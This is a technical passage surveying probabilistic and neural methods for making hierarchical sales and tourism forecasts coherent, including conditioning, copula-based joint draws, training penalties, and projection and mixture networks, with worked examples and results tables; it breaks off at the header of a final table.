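Damato, Zambon and colleagues (2026), in *fable.intermittent*, tested reconciliation on daily sales of 118 pasta products, four brands and their total. They forecast the products with a Tweedie distribution and the five aggregates with ordinary exponential smoothing. They then reconciled the forecasts with BUIS and two methods from *Probabilistic reconciliation of mixed-type hierarchical time series*, by Zambon, Azzimonti and colleagues (2024). MixCond conditions counts on continuous aggregates, while TDcond reconciles the aggregates first and then fits the products to them.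 The table gives scaled errors averaged over all 123 series.

| Method | Mean forecast (squared error) | 75% quantile | 97.5% quantile | 99.5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweedie for products, unadjusted | 0.741 | 0.433 | 0.138 | 0.052 |
| BUIS | 0.733 | 0.419 | 0.139 | 0.057 |
| MixCond | 0.735 | 0.420 | 0.142 | 0.060 |
| TDcond | 0.796 | 0.442 | 0.159 | 0.058 |
| Exponential smoothing for all, unadjusted | 0.803 | 0.568 | 0.159 | 0.060 |
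| MinT on the row above | 0.799 | 0.572 | 0.158 | 0.058 |

MinT looks poor here mainly because it started from worse forecasts, which it changed very little. BUIS improved the middle of the distribution by 1% to 3% but made the 99.5% quantile about 10% worse, and retailers use the high quantiles to set safety stock. This pattern would be expected if conditioning counts some evidence twice and makes the distribution too narrow. The models were local, and the table contains little information about the aggregates because 118 of the 123 series in the average are single products.

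Comiskey (2026), in *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series*, assumes that the bottom series are independent, computes the distribution of their sum, and multiplies the probability of each total u by e^(γu), choosing γ so that the mean matches the direct forecast of the total. This "tilting" keeps counts whole and non-negative, but it changes only the aggregates. For example, two Poisson forecasts with means 2 and 4 give a Poisson total with mean 6. Tilting that total to a direct forecast of 9 gives a Poisson distribution with mean 9, but the means of the parts still sum to 6, so the result is not coherent under the definition of Panagiotelis and colleagues. Conditioning the same three forecasts gives means of 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2.

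### Joint draws from separate quantiles

Many neural forecasters output only a list of quantiles for each series. A forecaster can still build joint draws from them by borrowing the dependence from past errors:

1. For each series, interpolate between the quantiles to get a full distribution, and choose a shape for the tails beyond the outermost ones.
2. For each date in a validation period, record the level at which each series' outcome fell in its forecast distribution, such as 0.9 for an outcome at the 90% quantile.
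3. Pick one of these dates at random and take the levels of all series on that date.
4. Read each series' new forecast at its level. Together, these values form one joint draw.

In the two-item example, a date with both items at level 0.9 gives sales of 75.4 and 70.5, a total of 145.9. A date with A at 0.9 and B at 0.1 gives 75.4 and 29.5, a total of 104.9. The forecaster repeats steps 3 and 4 many times, then either sums the bottom-level values in each draw or includes the aggregates in the draws and projects them.

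The joint distribution of the quantile levels is a copula, which describes how series move together separately from how each one behaves alone. Taking it from past errors assumes that the dependence will stay the same, and a chain-wide promotion can break that assumption by raising sales of many products at once. A validation period of 48 months provides only 48 patterns of levels, and the procedure cannot produce any others. If the forecast gives a 70% chance of no sales, an outcome of zero could correspond to any level between 0 and 0.7, and picking one at random weakens the measured dependence. For forecasts several steps ahead, the levels have to come from blocks of consecutive dates to preserve dependence over time.

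A Gaussian copula replaces the patterns with a correlation matrix and can generate new combinations. However, it makes extreme values in different series nearly independent far into the tails, which is a poor assumption if one heat wave can cause extreme demand for ice cream at every store in a region.

Older methods use similar ideas. Ben Taieb, Taylor and Hyndman reorder the draws for the bottom series so that their ranks match those of past residuals, sum them, and shift the means to match those of MinT. Panagiotelis and colleagues object that this requires exactly as many draws as residuals and uses only the means of the aggregate forecasts, not their spread. Jeon, Panagiotelis and Petropoulos sort the draws of every series and match those of the same rank. This makes all series rise and fall together, so the total in the two-item example would have a standard deviation of 28. In the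 simulations by Panagiotelis and colleagues, neither method had a better energy score than the unadjusted forecasts, though the sorting method had worked on wind power data, where the series are highly dependent. The forecasting company Nixtla's software library offers three ways to produce coherent draws: a normal distribution, resampled past errors, and a permutation of bottom-level draws.

### Six ways to reach the same total

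Many different sets of forecasts can be coherent. Hu and Kang show this with two stores whose demands are independent and gamma distributed, with means of 40 and 60 and standard deviations of 20 and 10. Management sets the total at 85. Each unit short costs 9 in Store 1 and 1.5 in Store 2, and each unsold unit costs 1 in either store. The last column gives the expected cost of using each pair of numbers as the stock allocation.

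| How the total of 85 enters | Store 1 | Store 2 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on demand being exactly 85 | 27.51 | 57.49 | 146.98 |
| Smallest change to the distribution that makes mean demand 85 | 28.70 | 56.30 | 140.62 |
| Project the means, equal weights (OLS) | 32.50 | 52.50 | 123.15 |
| Project the means, weighted by variance (WLS) | 28.00 | 57.00 | 144.31 |
| Cheapest allocation of 85 units | 51.11 | 33.89 | 91.11 |
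| Split equally by company policy | 42.50 | 42.50 | 96.87 |

Conditioning and WLS take most of the missing 15 units from Store 1 because its demand is less certain. But for stocking, that uncertainty is a reason to send Store 1 more, since running out there is expensive. Even an equal split, which uses no forecast, costs far less than stocking to any of the reconciled means.

Hu and Kang calculate all the costs in the table under the original demand distribution, which is right if the total of 85 is a limit on stock. If 85 is new information about demand, that distribution is out of date and the costs would change, so the table does not rank the methods as forecasts. A forecaster needs to know what the total represents before choosing a method.

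### Quantiles of sums and sums of quantiles

Hu and Kang prove that reconciling quantiles directly, such as the 95% quantiles of every series, as if they were point forecasts, generally gives the wrong quantiles. For any level other than 50%, a linear adjustment gives the correct quantiles for every base distribution only if each adjusted series depends on at most one base forecast, with a positive weight. Bottom-up, OLS, WLS and MinT all fail this condition because they compute the total from two or more freely varying series. Top-down with fixed positive proportions meets it, but only because it makes every item a fixed share of the total, so that all items rise and fall together.

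For normal distributions and bottom-up sums, the error from adding quantiles equals the standard normal quantile (1.645 at the 95% level) times the difference between the sum of the standard deviations and the standard deviation of the sum. In the two-item example, the 95% quantiles of A and B sum to 156.1. If the items are independent, this is 13.2 units above the total's true 95% quantile (1.645 × (28 − 20)). If their correlation is 0.8, it is only 2.3 units too high.

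The error can be much larger in a real hierarchy. Hu and Kang used quarterly Australian tourism data with 76 regions, eight states and a national total, and forecast one quarter ahead from 28 successive dates. They fitted exponential smoothing to each series and assumed a joint normal distribution with a shrunk covariance matrix. They calculated the 95% quantiles in two ways, by adjusting the base quantiles and by adjusting the whole distribution and taking its quantiles. The table shows the median difference between the two results as a percentage of the width of the reconciled 90% interval.

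| Level | Bottom-up | MinT |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 159.9% | 115.3% |
| States | 64.3% | 38.5% |
| Regions | 0% | 10.9% |

The national difference under bottom-up was about 3.2 million trips. By the formula above, a difference of 159.9% means that the regional standard deviations sum to about 4.2 times the national one. This ratio lies between 1, its value if all regions moved together, and 8.7, its value for 76 independent regions of equal size. The test measures how far apart the results of the two orders of calculation are under the same assumed normal distribution. It does not compare either result with actual trips, so it does not show how well that distribution fits.

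For a global model trained on quantile loss, quantiles should therefore be computed last, after building joint draws and making them coherent. If the resulting quantiles don't add up across levels, that doesn't indicate a mistake. A planning table that has to add up should show means, which can be computed from the same draws. The model's direct quantile forecasts for the aggregates remain useful for checking the assumed dependence. In the two-item example, a direct 90% interval of 110 ± 44 for the total points to a correlation of about 0.8, so if the summed draws give only ± 33, the copula probably understates that correlation.

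## Penalising disagreement during training

Reconciliation adjusts forecasts after a network has finished learning. A soft penalty instead changes what the network learns, by adding a term to the training loss that grows when forecasts disagree:

loss = forecast loss + λ × incoherence

The network still forecasts every series directly, and the weight λ sets how much a disagreement costs relative to a forecast error.

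### How the penalty moves forecasts

The simplest penalty is the squared coherence error. *Hierarchically Regularized Deep Forecasting* (Paria, Sen and colleagues, 2021) describes a method of this kind by Mishchenko and colleagues from 2019. In the one-shop example, the gap is d = T − A − B, where the letters now stand for forecasts. The gradient of λd² is 2λd with respect to T and −2λd with respect to each item. Training moves against the gradient, so when the total exceeds the sum of the items, the penalty lowers the total and raises both items. It compares forecasts only with one another, not with actual sales, so it adjusts accurate forecasts as strongly as inaccurate ones and can make the accurate ones worse.

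The forecast loss counteracts this pull. Suppose squared error alone would give forecasts of 100, 45 and 40, and each forecast can move freely. Setting the gradient of the combined loss to zero gives T = 100 − λd, A = 45 + λd and B = 40 + λd, so d = 15 / (1 + 3λ).

| λ | T | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 45 | 40 | 15 |
| 1 | 96.25 | 48.75 | 43.75 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 95.16 | 49.84 | 44.84 | 0.48 |
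| 100 | 95.02 | 49.98 | 44.98 | 0.05 |

No finite λ removes the gap, and as λ grows the forecasts approach 95, 50 and 45, the OLS result. The gap remains because the loss and the penalty have different minima, which happens whenever the best forecasts under the loss do not add up, for instance because the network's input is only each series' own past or because the loss targets medians. In a real network, all series also share parameters, so their forecasts cannot adjust freely, and the penalty applies only to the training data.

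### Choosing λ

Most forecasters try several values of λ and keep the one that does best on validation data. Mancuso, Piccialli and Sudoso (2020), in *A machine learning approach for forecasting hierarchical time series*, warn that the penalty has little effect if its weight is too small and that accuracy suffers if it is too large. They gave the two terms equal weight throughout. Their penalty compares the sum of the item forecasts with the actual total rather than with a forecast of that total, so it is closer to the loss function used by Sprangers and colleagues, which scores the aggregates of a bottom-up model, than to a penalty on disagreement.

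Nugteren and colleagues set the penalty weight λ according to how much incoherence planners can tolerate. They model the gap as normally distributed with mean zero and a fixed standard deviation σ, which amounts to a squared penalty with λ = 1/(2σ²) when the forecast loss is a negative log-likelihood. They reason that about 99% of gaps will then lie within 3σ, so a tolerance of 6 units implies σ = 2. This is a sensible way to set λ, but it does not guarantee that gaps stay within the tolerance, because training balances the penalty against the fit to the data. With error variances of 9, 3 and 3 for T, A and B, this penalty would shrink a gap of 15 units to 3.2, but a gap of 40 only to 8.4, which exceeds the tolerance.

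### Keeping large series from dominating

If the forecasts for a store that sells 3,000 units a day disagree by 10%, the squared gap is 90,000. For a product that sells 10 units a day across all stores, the same relative disagreement gives a squared gap of 1. Without scaling, training would reduce the gaps at the top of the hierarchy and have little effect on the rest. Paria and colleagues divide each aggregate by its number of bottom series, so that every parent becomes the mean of the bottom series below it.

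A coherence penalty does not work on series that have each been divided by their own standard deviation, because the scaled series no longer add up. Suppose T is the sum of A and B, where A has mean 60 and standard deviation 12, B has 50 and 16, and T has 110 and 20. Forecasts of 72 for A, 66 for B and 138 for T are coherent, but after subtracting the means and dividing by the standard deviations they become 1, 1 and 1.4. Penalising the difference between 1 + 1 and 1.4 would push the model away from coherent forecasts.

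Lino, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Transformer for Coherent Emergency Department Forecasting*, avoid this by converting forecasts back to patient counts before computing the penalty. Their network forecasts daily emergency visits for Portugal, five regions and 81 hospitals, and passes each level's forecasts down as inputs to the next. The penalty is quadratic for small gaps and linear for large ones, which limits the influence of the national total. With a weight of 0.3 on the penalty and 0.7 on the forecast loss, the network had the lowest coherence error of all the models whose forecasts are not made to add up by design. Its error was only about 13% below that of separate ARIMA models, a standard family of linear models, which had no penalty. Linear rules are much closer to additive than neural networks are, which makes the small difference less surprising.

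### Penalties on quantiles and distributions

SHARQ, the method in *Simultaneously Reconciled Quantile Forecasting of Hierarchically Related Time Series*, trains the bottom series first, without a penalty, and then works upwards one level at a time. The children's forecasts are fixed by the time their parent is trained, so the penalty moves only the parent. Under squared error, a parent with an actual value of y and children's forecasts that sum to s settles at

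(y + λs) / (1 + λ)

If y is 100 and s is 85, λ = 1 gives 92.5 and leaves a gap of 7.5. This order protects the item forecasts from a poor forecast of the total, but it also prevents a good one from improving them.

The penalty on the gap applies to the medians. For the other quantiles, SHARQ uses the fact that variances of independent series add, and penalises forecasts whose squared distances between quantile and median do not add up in the same way. In the earlier example of two items with standard deviations of 12 and 16, this rule is correct if the items are independent. If their correlation is 0.8, the penalty pulls the total's 95% quantile from the correct 153.7 towards 142.9, which would leave the shop short of stock.

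The experiments used Australian employment data and M5, with four types of forecasting model. SHARQ had a lower percentage error than the same model without a penalty in 19 of 24 comparisons above the bottom level. The scores are identical at the bottom level by design.

Kamarthi, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *When Rigidity Hurts*, penalise the distance between whole distributions. Their model, PROFHIT, forecasts a mean and a standard deviation for each series and assumes normal distributions. The penalty compares the parent's distribution with that of the sum of its children:

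D = ½ [ (σ² + d²) / (2s²) + (s² + d²) / (2σ²) − 1 ]

where d is the gap between the means, σ is the parent's standard deviation and s² is the sum of the children's variances. Dividing by variances makes D independent of the size of the series. But adding the children's variances again treats them as independent. For the two items with a correlation of 0.8, the correct distributions have a penalty of 0.08, and training can reduce it by making the total's distribution too narrow or the items' too wide.

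PROFHIT also has a layer that mixes the base forecasts of all series, so comparing it with other models would not isolate the effect of the penalty. Kamarthi and colleagues therefore trained a version without the penalty. The calibration error in the table measures how far the share of outcomes inside the prediction intervals differs from the stated probabilities.

| Data | CRPS, no penalty | CRPS, penalty | Calibration error, no penalty | Calibration error, penalty |
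|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian tourism | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Australian employment | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.227 | 0.184 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| US flu rates | 0.248 | 0.250 | 0.16 | 0.042 |
| Facebook Covid survey | 1.17 | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

The penalty improved both measures on the first three datasets, whose levels add up exactly. When recent values were missing, scores worsened much faster in the version without the penalty.

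### Penalties on the network's weights

A penalty on forecasts, like the loss of Sprangers and colleagues, requires a parent and all its children to be in the same training batch. Paria and colleagues avoid this by penalising the embeddings that identify each series. Their model, HiReD, sums two forecasts. The first is a linear autoregression whose weights change over time but are the same for every series on a given date, so its forecasts are exactly coherent. The second combines a few patterns common to the whole dataset, mostly weekly cycles, using the series' embedding as weights. It is coherent if each parent's embedding is the mean of the embeddings below it, because the aggregates are means.

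The penalty is the sum of squared distances between each parent's embedding and those of its bottom series. For fixed bottom embeddings, it is smallest when the parent is at their mean. But it also draws the bottom embeddings together. If two items have embeddings of 1 and 3 and the parent has 2, the forecasts are coherent but the penalty is still 2. The penalty therefore also encodes an assumption that items in the same group behave alike. Paria and colleagues prove, in a simplified linear model, that using this assumption can greatly reduce errors for the items when it holds.

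They measured the coherence error of the top series with and without the penalty, and for an ordinary recurrent network:

| Data | Recurrent network | HiReD, no penalty | HiReD, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorita (grocery sales) | 4.3% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| M5 | 4.2% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Australian tourism | 9.7% | 8.5% | 9.2% |

On Favorita, most of the improvement came from the design of the network rather than from the penalty. On the tourism data, the penalty made the top series less coherent and had little effect at the other levels. On M5, the penalty reduced the absolute percentage error of the total from 5.4% to 4.8% and left the error at the bottom level unchanged.

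Cristian, Harsha and colleagues (2025), in *CoRe*, penalise the last layer of the network. That layer computes the forecasts of all series as ŷ = Wz + b, where z is the output of the layer before it, W has one row of weights for each series and b holds the intercepts. Let M be the matrix that replaces each aggregate with the sum of its bottom series. The penalty is ‖W − MW‖ + ‖b − Mb‖, where the bars measure the size of a matrix or vector, and the coherence error satisfies

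‖ŷ − Mŷ‖ ≤ ‖z‖ ‖W − MW‖ + ‖b − Mb‖

Suppose z has two entries, and the rows of W are (3, 1) for T, (2, 0) for A and (1, 2) for B. The rows for A and B sum to (3, 2), so each unit of the second entry of z adds one less to the forecast for T than to the sum of the item forecasts. For z = (10, 4) and no intercepts, the forecasts for T, A and B are 34, 20 and 18, and the gap is 34 − (20 + 18) = −4. The penalty pushes the row for T towards the sum of the other two.

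The penalty depends only on the weights, so it does not need complete batches and also limits the gap on new data. Cristian and colleagues keep z small with batch normalisation, which rescales each entry of z to mean zero and variance one. The resulting guarantee is loose. By their formula, a bound that holds with 95% probability is about six times the width of the layer times the penalty, or roughly 380 times the penalty for a layer of 64 units. Unusual inputs can also produce a larger z than the training data did. Because W has one row for each series, a new hierarchy needs a new last layer.

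They tested one-step forecasts on three datasets of 207, 57 and 555 series. Each cell gives the coherence error, then the absolute error relative to the actual values:

| Method | Traffic | Employment | Tourism |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.037 / 0.039 | 0.09 / 0.45 | 0.065 / 1.1 |
| CoRe | 0.007 / 0.038 | 0.03 / 0.40 | 0.004 / 0.37 |
| PROFHIT | 0.034 / 0.06 | 0.04 / 0.42 | 0.014 / 0.44 |
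| Exact projection in the network | 0 / 0.037 | 0 / 0.40 | 0 / 0.80 |

CoRe was the most coherent of the soft methods. On traffic and employment, it was about as accurate as the exact projection, so allowing some incoherence did not improve accuracy there. The large gain on tourism is hard to interpret because the network without a penalty did worse than forecasting zero for every non-negative series, which would score 1.0.

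### A penalty combined with hierarchy embeddings

*Improving Coherence in Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting using Structured Temporal Fusion* (Pakhle, 2026) extends the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural forecaster that combines recurrent layers with attention. Its model, Hierarchical Temporal Fusion, adds a learned embedding for each series and level, and a squared penalty on the gap between each parent's forecast and those of its children.

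| Method | WRMSSE | Pinball loss | Coherence error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 0.842 | 0.216 | 0 |
| MinT | 0.765 | 0.204 | 0 |
| Same network without hierarchy | 0.691 | 0.172 | 0.121 |
| Hierarchical Temporal Fusion | 0.605 | 0.158 | 0.045 |

The coherence error fell by 63% and WRMSSE fell by 12%, but the experiment added the embeddings and the penalty together, so it does not separate their effects. The embeddings could account for much of the gain in accuracy, since they let the network treat each series differently, while the penalty is the more likely cause of the lower coherence error. Two more runs, one with only the embeddings and one with only the penalty, would have measured the effect of each.

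The table also does not show that the penalty beats reconciliation. Pakhle classes the bottom-up and MinT baselines as methods without deep learning, so their higher errors may simply reflect weaker base forecasts. A fairer comparison would apply bottom-up and MinT to the plain network's forecasts. Pakhle also normalises each series by its own mean and standard deviation, but does not say whether the penalty applies before or after reversing this step.

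### When the records do not add up

Soft penalties are easiest to justify when the recorded data are themselves incoherent. US health agencies report flu rates separately for states, regions and the nation, and reporting errors and delays make the figures disagree. Kamarthi and colleagues argue that forcing forecasts of such data to add up makes them less accurate, because the recorded figures do not add up either. They found that a λ of about 0.001 worked best on these data, compared with 0.01 on data that add up exactly. Nugteren and colleagues similarly argue that a rigid constraint can produce unrealistic forecasts when the model is misspecified.

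The evidence is stronger for relaxing the constraint than for adding the penalty. On the flu data, PROFHIT had a CRPS of 0.250, compared with 0.42 for the best method that forces its forecasts to add up. But PROFHIT without any penalty scored 0.248, and on the Facebook survey the penalty made CRPS 22% worse. On these two datasets, the penalty improved calibration but not CRPS.

Cristian and colleagues made 20 incoherent versions of each dataset by deleting a random 20% of the bottom series and keeping the original aggregates. CoRe had the lowest mean squared error on traffic (0.043, against 0.047 without a penalty and 0.068 with exact projection) and employment (0.029, against 0.036 and 0.033). But its bottom-level error on traffic was three times that of the network without a penalty. On tourism, the network without a penalty was the most accurate overall.

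Exact methods can also handle deleted series. If a total includes sales missing from the item series, the forecaster can add a series for the remainder, T − A − B, and forecast it like any other. The enlarged hierarchy then adds up in every period, as exact methods require.

### Exact sums after a soft penalty

Planners who allocate a fixed budget or stock need figures that add up exactly, because a gap of 0.5% on a total of 100,000 units leaves 500 units unassigned. They can get exact sums by projecting the penalised forecasts at the end. Super-resolution methods for satellite images face a similar constraint, since a sharpened image has to agree with the coarse one. *Super-resolution as Spatial Downscaling* (2026) includes a projection of this kind that requires no retraining.

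After the projection, however, the smaller gap is no longer a benefit, because forecasts trained without a penalty would add up too. In the example at the start of this section, λ = 1 gave 96.25, 48.75 and 43.75. OLS turns these into 95, 50 and 45, the same values it gives for the original 100, 45 and 40, so the penalty has no effect on the final forecasts.

The penalty can even do harm when reconciliation uses better weights. WLS with variances of 9, 3 and 3 moved the original forecasts to 91, 48 and 43, but with the same variances it moves the penalised forecasts to 94, 49.5 and 44.5. The penalty has already closed most of the gap by moving all three forecasts equally, so less remains for WLS to correct. The forecaster should therefore re-estimate the error covariances from the penalised network. In this example, MinT with the new covariance matrix would recover its original result.

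The penalty can improve projected forecasts only by improving what the network learns. It may do this by reducing overfitting or passing information between levels, as the results of Kamarthi and colleagues on exactly coherent data suggest. Testing this requires applying the same projection to networks trained with and without the penalty, and none of the experiments described here includes that comparison.

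## Neural networks whose outputs always add up

With a soft penalty, forecasts at different levels still don't add up exactly. If forecasts are adjusted after training, the network has minimised the error of the unadjusted forecasts rather than the final ones. A network avoids both problems if its last operation turns any input into coherent forecasts. Such a network is coherent by construction, because its outputs obey the sums whatever its parameters are, and its training loss measures the error of the final forecasts. The last operation can be a projection, a sum over the bottom series or a split of the total. This choice affects which kinds of dependence between series the network can express, and sometimes whether it can forecast a series that was not in its training data.

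### A projection as the last layer

Rangapuram, Werner and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Learning of Coherent Probabilistic Forecasts for Hierarchical Time Series*, build reconciliation into the network. Their model, usually called HierE2E, draws samples from a neural forecaster named DeepVAR and projects them. Sveçla (2023) explains the calculation in detail in *Hierarchical Data Forecasting for the Business Sector*.

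DeepVAR is a recurrent network. At each date, it takes in the latest values of all the series, their covariates and a summary of the past carried forward from the previous date. It then outputs a mean and a variance for each series. As *DeepHGNN* (2024) points out, each mean and variance depends on the past of every series. DeepVAR can also output covariances, but Rangapuram and colleagues left them out because bottom series in industrial data are often too sparse to estimate them from.

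Suppose the network outputs means of 100, 45 and 40 for the total T and items A and B, with standard deviations of 10, 5 and 5. One draw then goes through these steps:

1. The software draws a standard normal number for each series, say 0.3, 1 and 0.2.
2. It multiplies each number by the standard deviation and adds the mean, which gives 103, 50 and 41.
3. It multiplies this vector by a matrix M, which gives 99, 54 and 45.
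4. It repeats this for many draws, computes the loss from the results and updates the network's parameters.

The matrix is M = I − C′(CC′)⁻¹C, where C is the row (1 −1 −1) that expresses the sum. For the one-shop example,

```
       T     A     B
T    [ 2/3   1/3   1/3 ]
A    [ 1/3   2/3  -1/3 ]
B    [ 1/3  -1/3   2/3 ]
```

This is the OLS projection. It depends only on the hierarchy, so the software computes it once before training.

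Step 2 makes training possible. Gradients cannot normally pass through a random draw, but here the randomness comes from outside the network, so the draw is a differentiable function of the mean and standard deviation. Raising the network's mean for T by one unit raises the final draw by 2/3 for T and by 1/3 for each item. Training on an error in the final total therefore also adjusts the network's outputs for the items. The loss can be a likelihood, the pinball loss or the CRPS, since the software can compute any of them from enough draws. To forecast several steps ahead, the model feeds each projected draw back into the network as the latest observation, so whole simulated paths add up.

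The network's outputs before the projection need not be good forecasts. Means of 100, 45 and 40 give the same final means as 95, 50 and 45, so a loss computed only on the final means is the same for both sets, even though only the second is coherent.

Négiar and colleagues object that HierE2E does not model correlations directly and links the series only through the projection, which can limit correlations tightly. For example, no choice of the three variances before projection gives the two items with final standard deviations of 12 and 16 a correlation above 1/6 in a one-step forecast. The 95% quantile for the total can then be at most about 145, but it should be 154 if the true correlation is 0.8. This limit does not apply to items with equal standard deviations, and correlations can be higher at later steps because all series in a draw share the same simulated past.

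AWS's *New take on hierarchical time series forecasting improves accuracy*, a summary by the paper's authors, compares HierE2E with nine earlier methods on five datasets. HierE2E had the lowest error on four of them, 6% to 19% lower than the next best method. On the fifth, one method's error was 8% lower than HierE2E's. The summary suggests that coherence improves accuracy because it forces levels to share information, and reports consistent gains at the lowest level.

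Testing this explanation requires the same network with and without the projection. Utkarsh, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints*, include both in a newer comparison. They also propose a successor, ProbHardE2E, which projects the predicted distribution itself instead of single draws. If DeepVAR outputs a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, the projected distribution is normal with mean Pμ and covariance PΣP′, where P is the projection matrix. The CRPS of each series then has an exact formula:

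CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

where z is the outcome minus the forecast mean, divided by the standard deviation σ, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. For a mean of 110, a standard deviation of 20 and an outcome of 130, z is 1 and the CRPS is about 12. Training needs no random draws, which saves time. With 100 draws per step, an epoch took 3.3 to 4.6 times as long.

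ProbHardE2E has two versions. One uses the OLS projection, as HierE2E does. The other weights each series by the variance the network predicts for it, which amounts to WLS with new weights at every step. The table gives the CRPS, scaled by the size of the data and multiplied by 1,000. "Weighted afterwards" means that the projection with predicted variances is applied only after training.

| Data | DeepVAR, no projection | Weighted afterwards | HierE2E | ProbHardE2E, OLS | ProbHardE2E, weighted |
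|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian employment | 38.2 | 45.8 | 50.5 | 28.6 | 36.1 |
| Tourism, smaller set | 92.5 | 100.7 | 103.1 | 82.4 | 98.9 |
| Tourism, larger set | 158.1 | 176.9 | 161.3 | 156.4 | 155.2 |
| Bay Area traffic | 40.0 | 71.0 | 41.8 | 60.6 | 55.0 |
| Wikipedia page views | 229.4 | 264.7 | 216.5 | 215.8 | 212.1 |

HierE2E was more accurate than plain DeepVAR only on the Wikipedia data, so these results do not support the claim that the projection itself improves accuracy. ProbHardE2E with OLS did better than DeepVAR on four datasets. But it uses the same network and projection as HierE2E, so its advantage over HierE2E probably comes from how it computes the loss.

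There is better evidence for including the projection during training. A projection weighted by predicted variances gave a lower error on all five datasets when the network was trained with it than when it was added afterwards. Adding it afterwards was even worse than leaving the forecasts incoherent. One likely reason is that a network trained without the projection learns variances that describe its uncertainty, which may make poor weights. However, many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For example, HierE2E's score on the employment data was 50.5 ± 20.6.

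Utkarsh and colleagues conclude that OLS generally works better than the weighted projection on these hierarchies, but in their table OLS had the lower error on only two of the five datasets.

The projection can also make small forecasts negative, as it does when applied after training. Sveçla notes that a layer that solves a small optimisation problem can add further constraints, such as non-negativity, but the software must then solve that problem for each draw instead of multiplying by a fixed matrix. The model that produces the forecasts before projection can also be replaced. *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Operator-Valued Kernels* mentions Autoformer, a transformer network, as an alternative to DeepVAR.

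### Joint draws of the bottom series

A network can instead forecast the joint distribution of only the bottom series, then sum each sample drawn from it to get the higher levels. This makes the forecasts coherent, as in any bottom-up method, but modeling the dependence between series is difficult. A full covariance matrix for the 304 bottom series of the larger tourism dataset has 46,360 distinct entries. Several designs avoid needing a full matrix by making every series depend on the same few random variables.

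Olivares, Meetei and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Hierarchical Forecasting with Deep Poisson Mixtures*, use a set of scenarios. Their Deep Poisson Mixture Network (DPMN) outputs a Poisson rate, meaning expected sales, for each bottom series in each scenario, and a probability for each scenario. Within a scenario the series are independent:

P(y₁, …, y_m) = Σₖ wₖ × Poisson(y₁; λ₁ₖ) × … × Poisson(y_m; λ_mₖ)

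where wₖ is the probability of scenario k and λᵢₖ is the rate of series i in it. The sum of independent Poisson variables is again Poisson, with the rates added. To forecast an aggregate, the software therefore adds the rates within each scenario and keeps the probabilities. Suppose there are two scenarios for the shop:

| Scenario | Probability | Rate of A | Rate of B | Rate of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
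| Quiet day | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Busy day | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 11 |

Both items sell more on the busy day, so their sales have a correlation of 0.53, although they are independent within each scenario. The variance of the total is 23, but it would be 15 if the items had the same individual distributions and were independent. The probability that the shop sells nothing is 2.5%, and would be 1.3% with independent items. The series have to share the scenario probabilities, because otherwise a quiet day for A would be unrelated to a quiet day for B.

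The model forecasts sales as non-negative whole numbers, but its variance can never be smaller than its mean. For a product that reliably sells 95 to 105 units a day, the forecast's standard deviation is therefore at least 10. Having too few scenarios also leaves gaps in the forecasts for large aggregates. In a store whose 3,049 products sell about one unit each, the total has a standard deviation of only about 55 units within a scenario. If the scenarios have totals of 2,600, 3,000 and 3,400, the forecast gives almost no probability to a total of 2,800. Adding scenarios fills such gaps but requires more outputs.

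Olivares and colleagues train their model with a composite likelihood, which multiplies the likelihoods of smaller groups of series as if the groups were independent. This makes training on large datasets feasible, but the loss contains no direct information about dependence between groups. They report a CRPS 11.8% lower than existing coherent methods on Australian tourism and 8.1% lower on Favorita, a dataset of grocery sales from Ecuador. They found no significant difference from statistical methods on highway traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the hierarchy consists of random groups.

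*Hierarchically Coherent Multivariate Mixture Networks* (2023) generalises this approach. Its framework, HINT, attaches a joint mixture distribution to existing neural forecasters, trains it with a composite likelihood, then draws samples and reconciles each one. To handle differences of scale, the network normalises its inputs and converts the output distribution back to original units. The conversion has to come before the summing, because normalised series do not add up. The paper reports an average improvement of 13.2% over earlier methods on benchmark data.

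CLOVER, the model of Négiar and colleagues, replaces the scenarios with continuous factors. Its encoder applies the same convolutional network to the history of every series in the hierarchy. A further module mixes the results across series, and a decoder combines them with calendar variables and fixed attributes. For each bottom series and each future date, the network outputs a mean μ, a standard deviation σ for the series' own noise, and a row of factor loadings F. A draw is

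y = μ + σ z + F ε

where z is a separate standard normal number for each series and ε holds a few standard normal numbers that all series share. The covariance between two series is the product of their loadings, summed over the factors. For the items with standard deviations of 12 and 16 and a correlation of 0.8, one factor is enough:

| | Mean | Loading | Own noise | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
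| Item A | 60 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 12 |
| Item B | 50 | 14.3 | 7.2 | 16 |
| Total T | 110 | 25.0 | 8.9 | 26.6 |

The loadings add up across items, while the separate noises partly cancel. If ε is 1 and both z are 0, the draw is 70.7 for A, 64.3 for B and 135 for T. With 10 factors, the covariance matrix for the larger tourism dataset needs 3,344 numbers instead of 46,360. Négiar and colleagues used 5 to 20 factors, depending mostly on their graphics processor's memory.

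CLOVER replaces negative values with zero before summing. A similar step inflated Corani and colleagues' annual totals, but CLOVER computes its training loss after this replacement, so the network can learn lower means to compensate.

The loss is the sum of the CRPS over all series, including the aggregates. The CRPS scores one series at a time, but including the aggregates makes the loss sensitive to dependence between series. If the loadings are too small, the total's distribution is too narrow and its CRPS rises, even when both item forecasts are perfect. A loss on the bottom series alone would not reflect this error. Négiar and colleagues also tried the energy score, but the CRPS gave a lower overall error on all six datasets.

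The next table gives their scores for the whole hierarchy, again multiplied by 1,000. The last column shows a simple baseline that fits an ARIMA model to each bottom-level series, builds joint draws from past errors and sums them.

| Data | CLOVER | DPMN | HierE2E | ARIMA, summed draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
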